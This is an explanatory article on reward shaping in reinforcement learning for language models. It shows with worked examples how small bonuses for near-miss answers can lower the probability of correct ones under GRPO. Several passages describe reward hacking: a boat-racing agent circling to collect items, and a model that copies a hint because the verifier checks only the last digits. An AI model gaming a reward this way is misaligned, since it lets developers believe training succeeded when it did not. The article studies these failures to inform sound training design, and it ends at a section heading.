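# How reward shaping can move probability away from correct answers in reinforcement learning for language models

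## Verifiers, extra rewards and policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to train language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Many also add smaller rewards for features that tend to accompany good answers, such as a tidy format, a suitable length or a result close to the right one. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire even when a correct answer always earns the most. Training may raise the probability of wrong answers that earn the smaller rewards and lower the probability of correct ones. This drop, called displacement, can affect one particular correct answer or the correct mass, which is the total probability of all correct answers to a prompt.

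### The language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, y is the complete answer, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. The policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution over complete answers. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process with each token as a separate decision. The complete answer is a more convenient unit for tracking which answers gain probability and which lose it.

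The model computes its probabilities with the softmax function. It first gives every option a score, the logit, which can be any number. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

π(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′))

where z(y) is the logit of y and the sum runs over all options y′. In a real model the options are tokens. Theorists often apply softmax to complete answers directly, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, do. In their model each answer has a list of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of those features. In the simplest case no two answers share a feature, and each answer has a logit of its own.

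Suppose three options have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third options each lose more than half of their probability even though their logits didn't change. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so an option can lose probability merely because another option gained it.

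### The verifier

A verifier is an automatic check that returns 1 for an answer it accepts as correct and 0 otherwise. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives as examples a program that compares the final number with a reference answer, a set of unit tests for code, and a theorem prover. A verifier usually scores an answer only after the model has finished it. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Lambert and colleagues (2024).

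A verifier-only reward is just the verifier's output, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other. As Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) note in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, the expected reward on a prompt is therefore the probability that the model answers it correctly. This probability is the correct mass. The equivalence holds only as far as the verifier is accurate. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematical checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests never cover everything a program might do.

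### One training step

Policy gradient methods change the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. The most common version for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier work used Proximal Policy Optimization, which needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt.

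*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step samples 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. The reward function scores every answer, and the algorithm then computes each answer's advantage. Most of the argument about displacement depends on this quantity.

In its basic form, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward the policy currently earns on that prompt:

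A(y) = r(y) − V, with V = Σ π(y′) r(y′)

A positive advantage means that the answer did better than the policy's current average. The average V is unknown in practice, because nobody can list all possible answers, so GRPO uses the mean reward of the sampled group. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

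If the verifier accepts 4 of the 16 answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a correct opening step in a rejected answer gets the same negative advantage as the error that made the answer wrong.

The last part of the step changes the parameters. For each sampled answer, the algorithm computes the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. It multiplies this gradient by the answer's advantage and averages the results over the group. Each term in the average pushes its own answer's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Because all the answers share one set of parameters, each term can also change the probabilities of the other answers.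 GRPO also clips the ratio of each answer's new probability to its probability at the time of sampling, to limit how far a batch can move the model. Thrampoulidis and colleagues omit the clipping in their analysis of training with a single update per batch of fresh samples, where it has no effect.

Most versions add a brake on long-run drift, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

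KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 0.001, one-fortieth of that value, and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. This keeps the model close to a recent version of itself but still lets it move far from the starting model over the course of training.

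### Five kinds of extra reward

An auxiliary heuristic is an extra reward for a feature that developers expect to find in good answers. Adding one to the verifier's output gives the shaped reward:

r(y) = v(y) + λh(y)

Here v(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts answer y and 0 if it rejects it, h(y) is the heuristic's score, and λ is the heuristic's weight. A rejected answer still earns λh(y). A near-miss is an answer that the verifier rejects but the heuristic rewards, even if it is far from correct. For example, a completely wrong solution in perfect format is a near-miss under a format reward.

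Format rewards are the most familiar kind of extra reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received one for placing its reasoning between designated tags, and DeepSeek added it to the accuracy reward at equal weight. If each reward is worth 1, a wrong answer in the right tags gets half the total reward of a correct answer in the same tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, nevertheless rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, so rewarding wrong answers does not by itself prevent learning. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Logic-RL and DeepScaleR among several later projects that also rewarded format, but it found no rigorous test of whether this helped.

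Some developers use length rewards to penalise answers that run past a limit, while others use them to encourage a minimum amount of visible reasoning. One reward in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives +3 when the reasoning has between 100 and 400 characters and −1 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer is right.

Partial credit rewards a response for meeting some of a task's requirements. Shang and colleagues trained a model on prompts that each had two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. In one version of the experiment, they gave 0.5 for each constraint met. Only a response that meets both is correct, so a response that meets one is a near-miss that gets half the full reward.

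For tasks with a numerical answer, the heuristic can measure closeness to the right number. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, score a wrong answer â against the reference answer a by

p = 1 / (1 + |â − a| / max(|a|, 1))

and multiply the result by a weight. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 98 scores 0.98 before weighting, and an answer of 50 scores 0.67. An answer of 0 still scores 0.5, so the formula is generous to guesses that are not close at all. Jha and Kumar had first used a correctness gate, a rule that pays the heuristic only when the verifier accepts the answer. They dropped it because every wrong answer then earned zero again, and that was the problem they had set out to solve.

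A process reward scores the steps of a solution. In one variant of the method in *DeepSeekMath*, a trained model grades each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades from that point on. If a developer adds such grades to a verifier's output, they serve as h(y). A solution with ten plausible steps and a false conclusion can then have a large h(y).

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) considers a reward with one value for correct answers, a second for wrong answers in the right format and a third for everything else. Only the differences between the three values affect training. The advantage is each reward minus the average, so a constant added to every reward cancels out.

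### Why developers add them

If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, every reward is 0, the group mean is 0 and so is every advantage. The prompt then teaches the model nothing under a verifier-only reward. (The standard deviation is 0 as well. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as the definition in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) does.)

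On hard tasks this can be normal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a project on questions about heart medicine, only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under pass/fail grading. At that rate, with the project's six answers per group and successes spread evenly over the prompts, about 98 percent of groups would contain no success. Some answers that earned zero had met around nine tenths of the graders' criteria. With graded rewards, 62.2 percent of answers earned something, and most groups contained differences in reward to learn from.

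Whether a model needs partial credit depends on how often it succeeds at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training video-generating models on puzzles with a pass/fail reward. After 1,000 steps, success on mazes rose from 66.1 to 72.9 percent, but success on FlowFree, a harder puzzle, rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) recommends training on worked examples first, then using partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

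The motive is sound and has a long history in reinforcement learning, where shaping usually aims to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping, a classical construction, guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Adding λh(y) to a verifier's output does not guarantee this in general. Even when the correct answer remains the best one, such a guarantee would cover only the end point of training, not what happens along the way.

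### Displacement and reward hacking

Extra rewards have a better-known danger, reward hacking, in which a wrong answer earns at least as much as a correct one. Yang and colleagues give the standard example of a boat-racing game in which the trained system circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race. An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why the definition includes ties. The task was to replace a series of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning. Copying the hint earned the same reward as answering correctly, so the reward did not favour the correct answer.

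Displacement can occur without such a flaw, even when the correct answer receives a strictly higher reward than every other answer, so that a policy with the highest possible expected reward would give only correct answers. Shang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use the term reward hacking for cases where a bad answer receives a higher reward than the best one. They then describe a less obvious error, in which a bad answer starts out more probable than the best answer and its reward is above the policy's initial average but below the best answer's reward. Training can then stall around the bad answer for a long time, although the reward function ranks the two answers correctly.

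A developer who checks that correct answers always earn the highest reward has ruled out reward hacking, at least where the verifier is reliable, but has not ruled out displacement. Training curves may not be enough to tell the two apart either. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and either problem could produce a curve of that shape.

### A policy with three answers

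A small example makes displacement easy to follow. Take one prompt, say a hard arithmetic problem, and a policy that can give three answers:

| Answer | Probability | Verifier | Auxiliary heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 0.02 | accepts | may or may not pay |
| Near-miss | 0.68 | rejects | pays |
| Other wrong answers, treated as one | 0.30 | rejects | does not pay |

There is only one correct answer, so the correct mass is its probability, 0.02. The near-miss might be a well-organized solution with a mistake in the last line. The shaped reward is highest for the correct answer, lower but still positive for the near-miss, and zero for the other wrong answers. The policy is 34 times as likely to produce the near-miss as the correct answer.

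## How one update can lower the probability of a correct answer

The near-miss has far more influence on a policy gradient update than the correct answer because it is much more common. We can derive the size of that influence under two simplifying assumptions: each complete answer has its own logit, and the update uses the exact gradient, computed over all possible answers instead of a sample. Under these assumptions, the correct answer can lose probability on the first update even though it has the highest reward and the largest advantage.

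### From rewards to probabilities

A small increase in the logit of y raises the probability of y at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other answer y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). Weighting these changes by the rewards gives the effect on the policy's average reward V:

∂V/∂z(y) = π(y)(1 − π(y)) r(y) − Σ π(y)π(y′) r(y′) = π(y)(r(y) − V) = π(y)A(y)

where the sum runs over the answers other than y. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this quantity. If the steps are very small, training resembles a continuous process in time t, and

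dz(y)/dt = π(y)A(y)

Shang and colleagues give the same equation for answers that share no features. As in any policy gradient update, the sign of the advantage A(y) sets the direction of the update. The probability π(y) appears because the expected reward depends more on common answers than on rare ones. Sampled training produces the same factor, since an answer that makes up one sample in fifty contributes one term in fifty to the average update. A common answer with a small advantage can therefore gain probability relative to a rare answer with a large advantage.

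A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because softmax divides by a sum over all the answers. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and differentiating gives

d log π(y)/dt = π(y)A(y) − Σ π(y′)² A(y′)

where the sum now runs over all answers, including y. It is the average speed of the logits, with each answer weighted by its probability. (One factor of π comes from the logit's own speed and the other from the weighting.) This average is the same for every answer, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average, or falls more slowly. The log-probability measures proportional change: a rate of −0.02 means that the probability is shrinking by about 2 percent per unit of training time.

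### The three-answer policy, step by step

With a verifier-only reward, the correct answer receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. The average reward is V = 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The table gives each answer's advantage, the speed of its logit, its contribution to the average speed, and the resulting change in its log-probability.

| Verifier-only reward | π | r | A | πA | π²A | Change in log π |
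| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 0.02 | 1 | +0.98 | +0.0196 | +0.0004 | +0.0303 |
| Near-miss | 0.68 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.0136 | −0.0092 | −0.0029 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.30 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.0060 | −0.0018 | +0.0047 |

The π²A column sums to −0.0107. Subtracting this sum from the correct answer's +0.0196 gives +0.0303, so the correct answer's probability grows by about 3 percent per unit of time. The other wrong answers have a negative advantage but also gain a little probability, because their logits fall more slowly than the average.

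If the heuristic now gives the near-miss a reward of 0.5 and the correct answer still receives 1, the average reward rises to V = 0.02 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.36.

| 0.5 for the near-miss | π | r | A | πA | π²A | Change in log π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 0.02 | 1 | +0.64 | +0.0128 | +0.0003 | −0.0198 |
| Near-miss | 0.68 | 0.5 | +0.14 | +0.0952 | +0.0647 | +0.0626 |
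| Other wrong answers | 0.30 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.1080 | −0.0324 | −0.1406 |

The near-miss has less than a quarter of the correct answer's advantage but is 34 times as common, so its logit rises more than seven times as fast. The π²A column now adds up to +0.0326. The correct answer's logit still rises, at +0.0128, but more slowly than the average, so its log-probability changes at 0.0128 − 0.0326 = −0.0198.

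After a single update with a step size of 1, the probability of the correct answer falls from 2.00 to 1.95 percent, that of the near-miss rises from 68.0 to 72.1 percent, and that of the other wrong answers falls from 30.0 to 26.0 percent. The average reward rises from 0.36 to 0.38. A developer who watches only the total reward would see an improvement, although the model has become slightly less accurate.

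### Where the sign changes

The rate is linear in the bonus. If the near-miss earns b, the correct answer's log-probability changes at

0.0303 − 0.1001 b

which is zero at b ≈ 0.30. Smaller bonuses already affect the competition between the two answers. Above b = 0.0625 the near-miss earns more than the policy's average, so its logit starts to rise. Above about 0.14 its logit rises faster than the correct answer's, and the gap between them widens. Between 0.14 and 0.30 the correct answer falls further behind the near-miss but still gains probability, at the expense of the other wrong answers. Only above 0.30 does it lose probability outright.

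These figures assume that only the near-miss gets the heuristic's bonus. A format reward would normally also go to a correct answer in the right format. If both get the bonus, the rewards are 1 + b, b and 0, and the critical value rises to about 0.43. A bonus of 0.5 still lowers the probability of the correct answer, but the change is −0.005 instead of −0.020.

The starting probabilities matter even more. In the next table, the other wrong answers keep a combined probability of 0.30, the correct answer and the near-miss split the remaining 0.70, and again only the near-miss earns a reward.

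| Correct answer at the start | Near-miss at the start | Bonus above which the correct answer loses probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.699 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

In the last row, a bonus must be at least as large as the correct answer's own reward to displace that answer, but in the first row, 2 percent of the full reward is enough. This is a problem for reward shaping because developers add heuristics mainly for prompts on which the model rarely succeeds.

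An update can lower the probability of a correct answer with an above-average reward only if the answers start with unequal probabilities. If all K answers start with the same probability, the advantages add up to zero, so Σ π(y′)² A(y′) is also zero. The correct answer's log-probability then changes at a rate of A/K, which is positive because its reward is above average.

The effect also depends on how the wrong answers divide their share of the probability. The example treats all the other wrong answers as one, with a single logit that falls quickly and frees probability for the rest. Suppose instead that their 0.30 is split among a hundred different answers with a probability of 0.003 each. Each of their logits then falls very slowly, the correct answer gets less of the freed probability, and the critical bonus drops from 0.30 to about 0.18. Splitting the near-miss has the opposite effect.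 If it is also a hundred answers, at 0.0068 each, none of them is common enough to pull ahead, and with a bonus of 0.5 the correct answer gains at about +0.012. When each answer has a separate logit, displacement therefore requires a particular wrong answer to be common, and a common type of wrong answer is not enough.

The same bonus can help when the model usually fails in one particular way. Suppose it leaves the answer blank with probability 0.78, gives the near-miss with probability 0.20, and gives the correct answer with probability 0.02. A verifier-only reward raises the correct answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.032. Adding a reward of 0.5 for the near-miss increases that rate to 0.075, more than double. The bonus raises the average reward, so the blank answer loses probability faster, and some of that probability goes to the correct answer.

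### A condition for any parameterisation

A real language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from one shared set of parameters θ, not from separate logits. For a single prompt, there is still an exact condition for displacement when gradients are exact and steps are small. It is derived below from the definitions, not taken from a theorem in the literature.

Let p be the correct mass and H = Σ π(y)h(y) the average heuristic reward. The expected shaped reward is p + λH. Gradient ascent moves the parameters along its gradient:

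dθ/dt = ∇p + λ∇H

Here ∇p is the direction in parameter space that raises the correct mass fastest, and ∇H is the direction that raises the heuristic reward fastest. By the chain rule, the correct mass changes at the inner product of ∇p with the movement of the parameters:

dp/dt = ⟨∇p, ∇p + λ∇H⟩ = ‖∇p‖² + λ⟨∇p, ∇H⟩

The first term is a squared length and can't be negative, so with a verifier-only reward (λ = 0) the correct mass can't fall in this setting. The inner product in the second term is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they broadly oppose each other. With a positive weight, the correct mass falls exactly when

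λ⟨∇p, ∇H⟩ < −‖∇p‖²

If the inner product is negative, displacement begins at the critical weight λ* = ‖∇p‖² / |⟨∇p, ∇H⟩|. In the three-answer policy, with h = 1 for the near-miss and 0 otherwise, ‖∇p‖² is 0.000605 and the inner product is −0.002002, so λ* ≈ 0.30, as before.

An update can lower the probability of a correct answer even if the two gradients don't point in opposite directions. In the example, the angle between them is about 106 degrees, only a little more than a right angle, but that is enough because ∇H is about twelve times as long as ∇p.

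The difference in length comes from the rarity of the correct answer. Writing ∇p as a sum over correct answers,

∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

shows that every term carries the probability of a correct answer. As the correct mass shrinks, ∇p tends to shrink in proportion. The helpful term ‖∇p‖² then shrinks with p², while the harmful one shrinks only with p. If the angle and the length of ∇H stay about the same, the critical weight is roughly proportional to the correct mass. The first rows of the table of starting probabilities follow this pattern.

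A KL penalty has no effect on the first update if training starts at the reference policy, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The penalty starts to pull the policy back toward the reference only after the policy has moved.

Parameterizing the policy differently can reverse the result even when the probabilities and rewards stay the same. Suppose the correct answer and the near-miss share every line except the last, and the policy makes two choices, each with its own logits. It starts the shared solution with a probability of 0.70 or gives some other wrong answer with a probability of 0.30. If it starts the shared solution, it writes the right last line about 2.9 percent of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The correct answer, the near-miss and the other wrong answer again have probabilities of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30.

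With a reward of 0.5 for the near-miss, the correct answer's log-probability now rises at about +0.084, compared with +0.041 under a verifier-only reward. The bonus helps because it makes the steps the near-miss shares with the correct answer more likely. At the last line, the right ending still gets a higher reward than the wrong one, so its probability rises relative to the wrong ending's.

The calculation with one logit per answer is therefore too pessimistic for a near-miss whose only error is in the last line. It fits better when the near-miss diverges from the correct answer early, for example by using a familiar method that doesn't work for the problem. A real network is more complicated than either version because it uses the same weights at every position in the text.

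### Answers that share features

Shang and colleagues describe the interaction between answers explicitly in their Proposition 1. If φ(y) is the vector of answer y's features, its logit changes under exact gradients at

dz(y)/dt = π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(y′)A(y′)⟨φ(y′), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over the answers other than y. The first term is the answer's effect on itself. The second adds the effect of every other answer, in proportion to how similar its features are. If training raises y′, it also raises answers with similar features and lowers answers whose inner product with it is negative. When all the vectors have length 1 and every pair has an inner product of zero, the sum disappears and the equation reduces to π(y)A(y).

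To see how much similarity matters, give the correct answer and the near-miss an inner product of s, keep the other wrong answers unrelated to both, and pay the near-miss 0.5 as before. The correct answer's log-probability now changes at

−0.0198 + 0.0846 s

At s = 0, the change is the displacement already calculated. Above s ≈ 0.23, it becomes positive because raising the near-miss also raises the correct answer, and at s = 0.5 it is +0.023. If s is negative, raising the near-miss lowers the correct answer, so the loss is larger than in the original example. Shang and colleagues also prove that when the inner product is negative, a mediocre answer delays training further and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best answer, whereas when it is positive, attraction to the mediocre answer does not necessarily obstruct training.

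Shared features can also make the hundred different near-misses displace the correct answer, though none was common enough to do so with separate logits. Suppose any two near-misses have an inner product of 0.5, while the correct answer remains unrelated to them. Updates to the other ninety-nine then also raise each near-miss's logit, and the correct answer's log-probability changes at a rate of about −0.020, much as it did with a single dominant near-miss. Even an inner product of 0.2 makes it fall slightly. Many rare wrong answers of the same type can therefore have the same effect as one common wrong answer, if the model represents them similarly enough.

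This is probably the more realistic picture for a format reward, since two tidy but wrong solutions rarely match word for word. Displacement then depends on whether the correct answer shares the rewarded feature. If correct solutions are just as tidy, their probability may rise along with that of the other tidy solutions.

Proposition 1 assumes fixed features, exact gradients and a single prompt, all of which Shang and colleagues acknowledge are simplifications. In a neural network, the similarities between answers change as training changes the weights, and updates on one prompt also affect others, so the proposition doesn't establish what happens in a trained network.

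### The softmax gravity well

The idea that a common but inferior option can attract a softmax policy predates reinforcement learning with verifiers. Mei, Xiao and colleagues named this effect the softmax gravity well in their 2020 paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. Using the same equation for the logits, they pointed out that π(y)A(y) can be larger for a common suboptimal option than for a rare optimal one. In one experiment, they ran softmax policy gradient with exact gradients on problems with six options and random rewards. The policy soon settled on the best option from some starting points, but from others it stayed near an inferior option and took many orders of magnitude longer to reach the best one.

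Their theorem concerns the time it takes to get away. For any step size up to 1, there is a starting policy from which training cannot escape a suboptimal option before the time

C / (Δ · π(a*))

where π(a*) is the starting probability of the best option, Δ is the difference in reward between the best option and the next best, and C is a positive constant. The rarer the best option is at the start, the longer the policy can remain stuck.

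The theorem does not prove that the policy moves towards the inferior option in the first place, or that the best option loses probability on the way. Comparing the values of π(y)A(y) doesn't prove the second point either. In the three-answer policy, the near-miss has a larger value than the correct answer once the bonus exceeds 0.14, but the correct answer loses probability only above 0.30. Mei and colleagues do show an actual loss in a plot for three options with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, where the best option's probability falls throughout a region near the second-best option. Shang and colleagues later filled part of this gap by proving that the attraction can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

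*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves that a softmax policy gradient update can reduce the probability of the best action. The proof uses a rough bound, so when rewards are between 0 and 1, its condition can hold only if the step size is above 1. Language model training typically uses smaller steps. The three-answer calculation gives one example of the effect at these step sizes, since its rate of −0.0198 applies to arbitrarily small steps.

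With exact gradients and a separate logit for each option, the best option's loss of probability is temporary. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the policy eventually reaches the best option from any starting point. After t updates, the expected reward is at most 1/(c²t) below the optimum, where c is the best option's lowest probability during training. Displacement makes c smaller. If the best option falls to a tenth of its starting probability before it recovers, the bound becomes at least a hundred times weaker than it would have been without the fall. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual delay may be shorter.

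For three options with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, the same paper identifies a safe region. The best option can no longer lose probability once

π₁/π₃ ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the condition requires the correct answer to be at least half as likely as the other wrong answers. In the example it is one-fifteenth as likely. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy that doesn't meet it may or may not displace the correct answer.

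Mei and colleagues show how much the starting probabilities matter, using three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. Swapping the first two probabilities leaves it near the second-best option for more than 7,000 updates. They say the best option's probability falls initially in the second case, but their update rule first raises it from 0.01 to about 0.03 over a few dozen steps, while the second-best option's probability also rises and the bad option's falls. The best option's probability starts to fall once the second-best option holds about half of the total. A correct answer can therefore gain probability on the first update and lose it later under the same reward.

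An update can lower the probability of the correct answer because each logit's speed includes the factor π(y). Mei and colleagues note that removing this factor gives a different method, mirror descent, in which each logit grows at a rate equal to its answer's reward. The log-probability of an answer then changes at a rate equal to its advantage A(y), so the answer with the highest reward always gains. In the three-answer policy with the 0.5 bonus, the correct answer would rise at +0.64 instead of falling at −0.02. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the loss comes from the way policy gradient weights them. But the factor is hard to remove in a language model. The model generates answers in proportion to their probability, so cancelling π(y) would mean dividing each sampled answer's contribution by its probability, which makes the update extremely noisy for rare answers. Mei and colleagues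 also tried larger step sizes and normalised gradients on simple problems, and neither worked well.

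## How small bonuses gain force in groups of sampled answers

The critical bonus of 0.30 in the three-answer policy applies when gradients are exact. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small group of samples, and GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. On prompts where correct answers are rare, sampling and normalization together can lower the critical bonus almost to zero.

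### Groups in which every answer fails

Suppose training samples eight answers from the three-answer policy. The probability that none of them is correct is 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent. Such a group produces no update under a verifier-only reward, so the policy learns from only about 15 percent of its groups.

A bonus for near-misses produces updates from most of the groups that would otherwise produce none. About 80 percent of all groups contain near-misses and other failures but no correct answer. In these groups, only the bonus makes the rewards differ, so the update makes near-misses more likely and other failures less likely. The update contains no information about which answers are correct, although Shang and colleagues found cases where partial credit succeeded and a pass/fail reward failed.

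Such groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 samples per prompt, nearly 45 percent of groups contained only wrong answers early in training, and about 35 percent still did at the end. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability that a group of G answers is silent under a verifier-only reward as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the correct mass. Using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44 percent of groups would be silent at eight samples and 17 percent at 64. Both figures include groups in which every answer is correct.

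A developer can deal with silent groups, where the answers are all correct or all wrong, without adding a heuristic. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples other prompts instead. With a shaped reward, the filter would have to use the verifier's output, because a bonus makes the total rewards differ. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. With four samples per group, this beat Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, by 45.4 percentage points. With eight samples, the gap was only about four points. On fresh samples, the average update has the same direction under both rules, but with four samples per group it is about 2.7 times as long under fixed advantages, so part of the gain may come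 from larger steps.

### Why the size of the bonus cancels

Take a group with five near-misses and three other failures, and pay each near-miss λ. The mean reward is 0.625λ and the standard deviation is about 0.484λ. The standardised advantages are

near-miss: (λ − 0.625λ) / 0.484λ ≈ +0.77

other failure: (0 − 0.625λ) / 0.484λ ≈ −1.29

The verifier gives every answer in this group the same score, so only the bonus separates them. The weight λ appears in every term and cancels, so a bonus of 0.005 produces the same update as a bonus of 0.5. A developer might choose a small weight so that the heuristic only breaks ties, but that doesn't limit the heuristic's effect here because all the answers are tied.

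The cancellation is not quite exact, because of the small constant ε in the denominator. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the advantage for any group whose members all receive the same answer reward:

Aᵢ = (bᵢ − b̄) / (s + ε/λ)

Here bᵢ is the heuristic's score before weighting, b̄ is its mean in the group, s is its standard deviation, and ε is 10⁻⁶. In the group above, ε reduces the advantages by about 0.2 percent at λ = 0.001. It would halve them only if λ fell to about 0.000002.

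Gwak and Ritter limited their bonus to 0.05 in either direction, while the rewards for agreeing and disagreeing with the group's majority differed by 2. In unanimous groups, the bonus still produced advantages of ordinary size. Because they trained without reference answers, a unanimous group could be wrong. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was nevertheless 2.08 points higher than without the bonus, so the amplified bonus does no harm if its heuristic happens to favour useful answers.

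The same thing happens when every answer is correct. If seven correct answers follow the required format and one does not, a format bonus of any size gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a composite reward can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *EFRame* (2025) warns that wrong answers can gain from being short and correct ones can lose from being long, and recommends binary rewards where possible.

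*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a severe case of this effect in a task where models recommended items and the reward depended on how many people had named each item. When a group of sampled answers hit only one item, normalizing rewards within the group gave that hit the same advantage whether one of 40 people had named the item or all 40 had. A run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another run, which used a different model and also controlled the length of the lists, trained normally. The paper treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

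### A group with one correct answer

If one of the three other failures is instead a correct answer and each near-miss earns 0.5, the mean reward is 0.4375, slightly less than a near-miss earns.

| Answer | Number in the group | Advantage, verifier-only reward | Advantage, 0.5 for each near-miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | +2.65 | +1.88 |
| Near-miss | 5 | −0.38 | +0.21 |
| Other failure | 2 | −0.38 | −1.46 |

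With the bonus, the near-misses are rewarded instead of penalized. If each answer has its own logit, training on this group still raises the probability of the correct answer, but only about half as much as with a verifier-only reward.

A bonus of 0.05 leaves the correct answer's advantage almost unchanged at 2.64, and the near-misses earn more than the group's average only if the bonus exceeds one third. Because the bonus goes to wrong answers, it also lowers the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.33 to 0.30. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as a source of instability, because when two rewards tend to go to different answers, the shared standard deviation can become very small and turn noise into large advantages.

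Keeping the bonus weight small protects the correct answer only in groups that contain it, and groups without it are much more common. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, GRPO with a verifier-only reward changes the correct answer's log-probability at a rate of +0.078 in the three-answer policy. A near-miss bonus of 0.001 hardly affects that contribution but adds −0.134 from groups without a correct answer, bringing the total to −0.056. The correct answer therefore loses probability at a bonus 300 times smaller than the critical value under exact gradients.

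This effect comes from using small groups. As a group grows, its standard deviation approaches a fixed value for the prompt, so dividing by it changes only the step size, and the critical bonus returns to 0.30. This takes many samples when correct answers are rare. Even with 64 samples per group, 27 percent of groups would contain no correct answer. The calculation still assumes one logit per answer, and features shared between answers could reverse the result, as they can under exact gradients.

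### Leaving out the standard deviation

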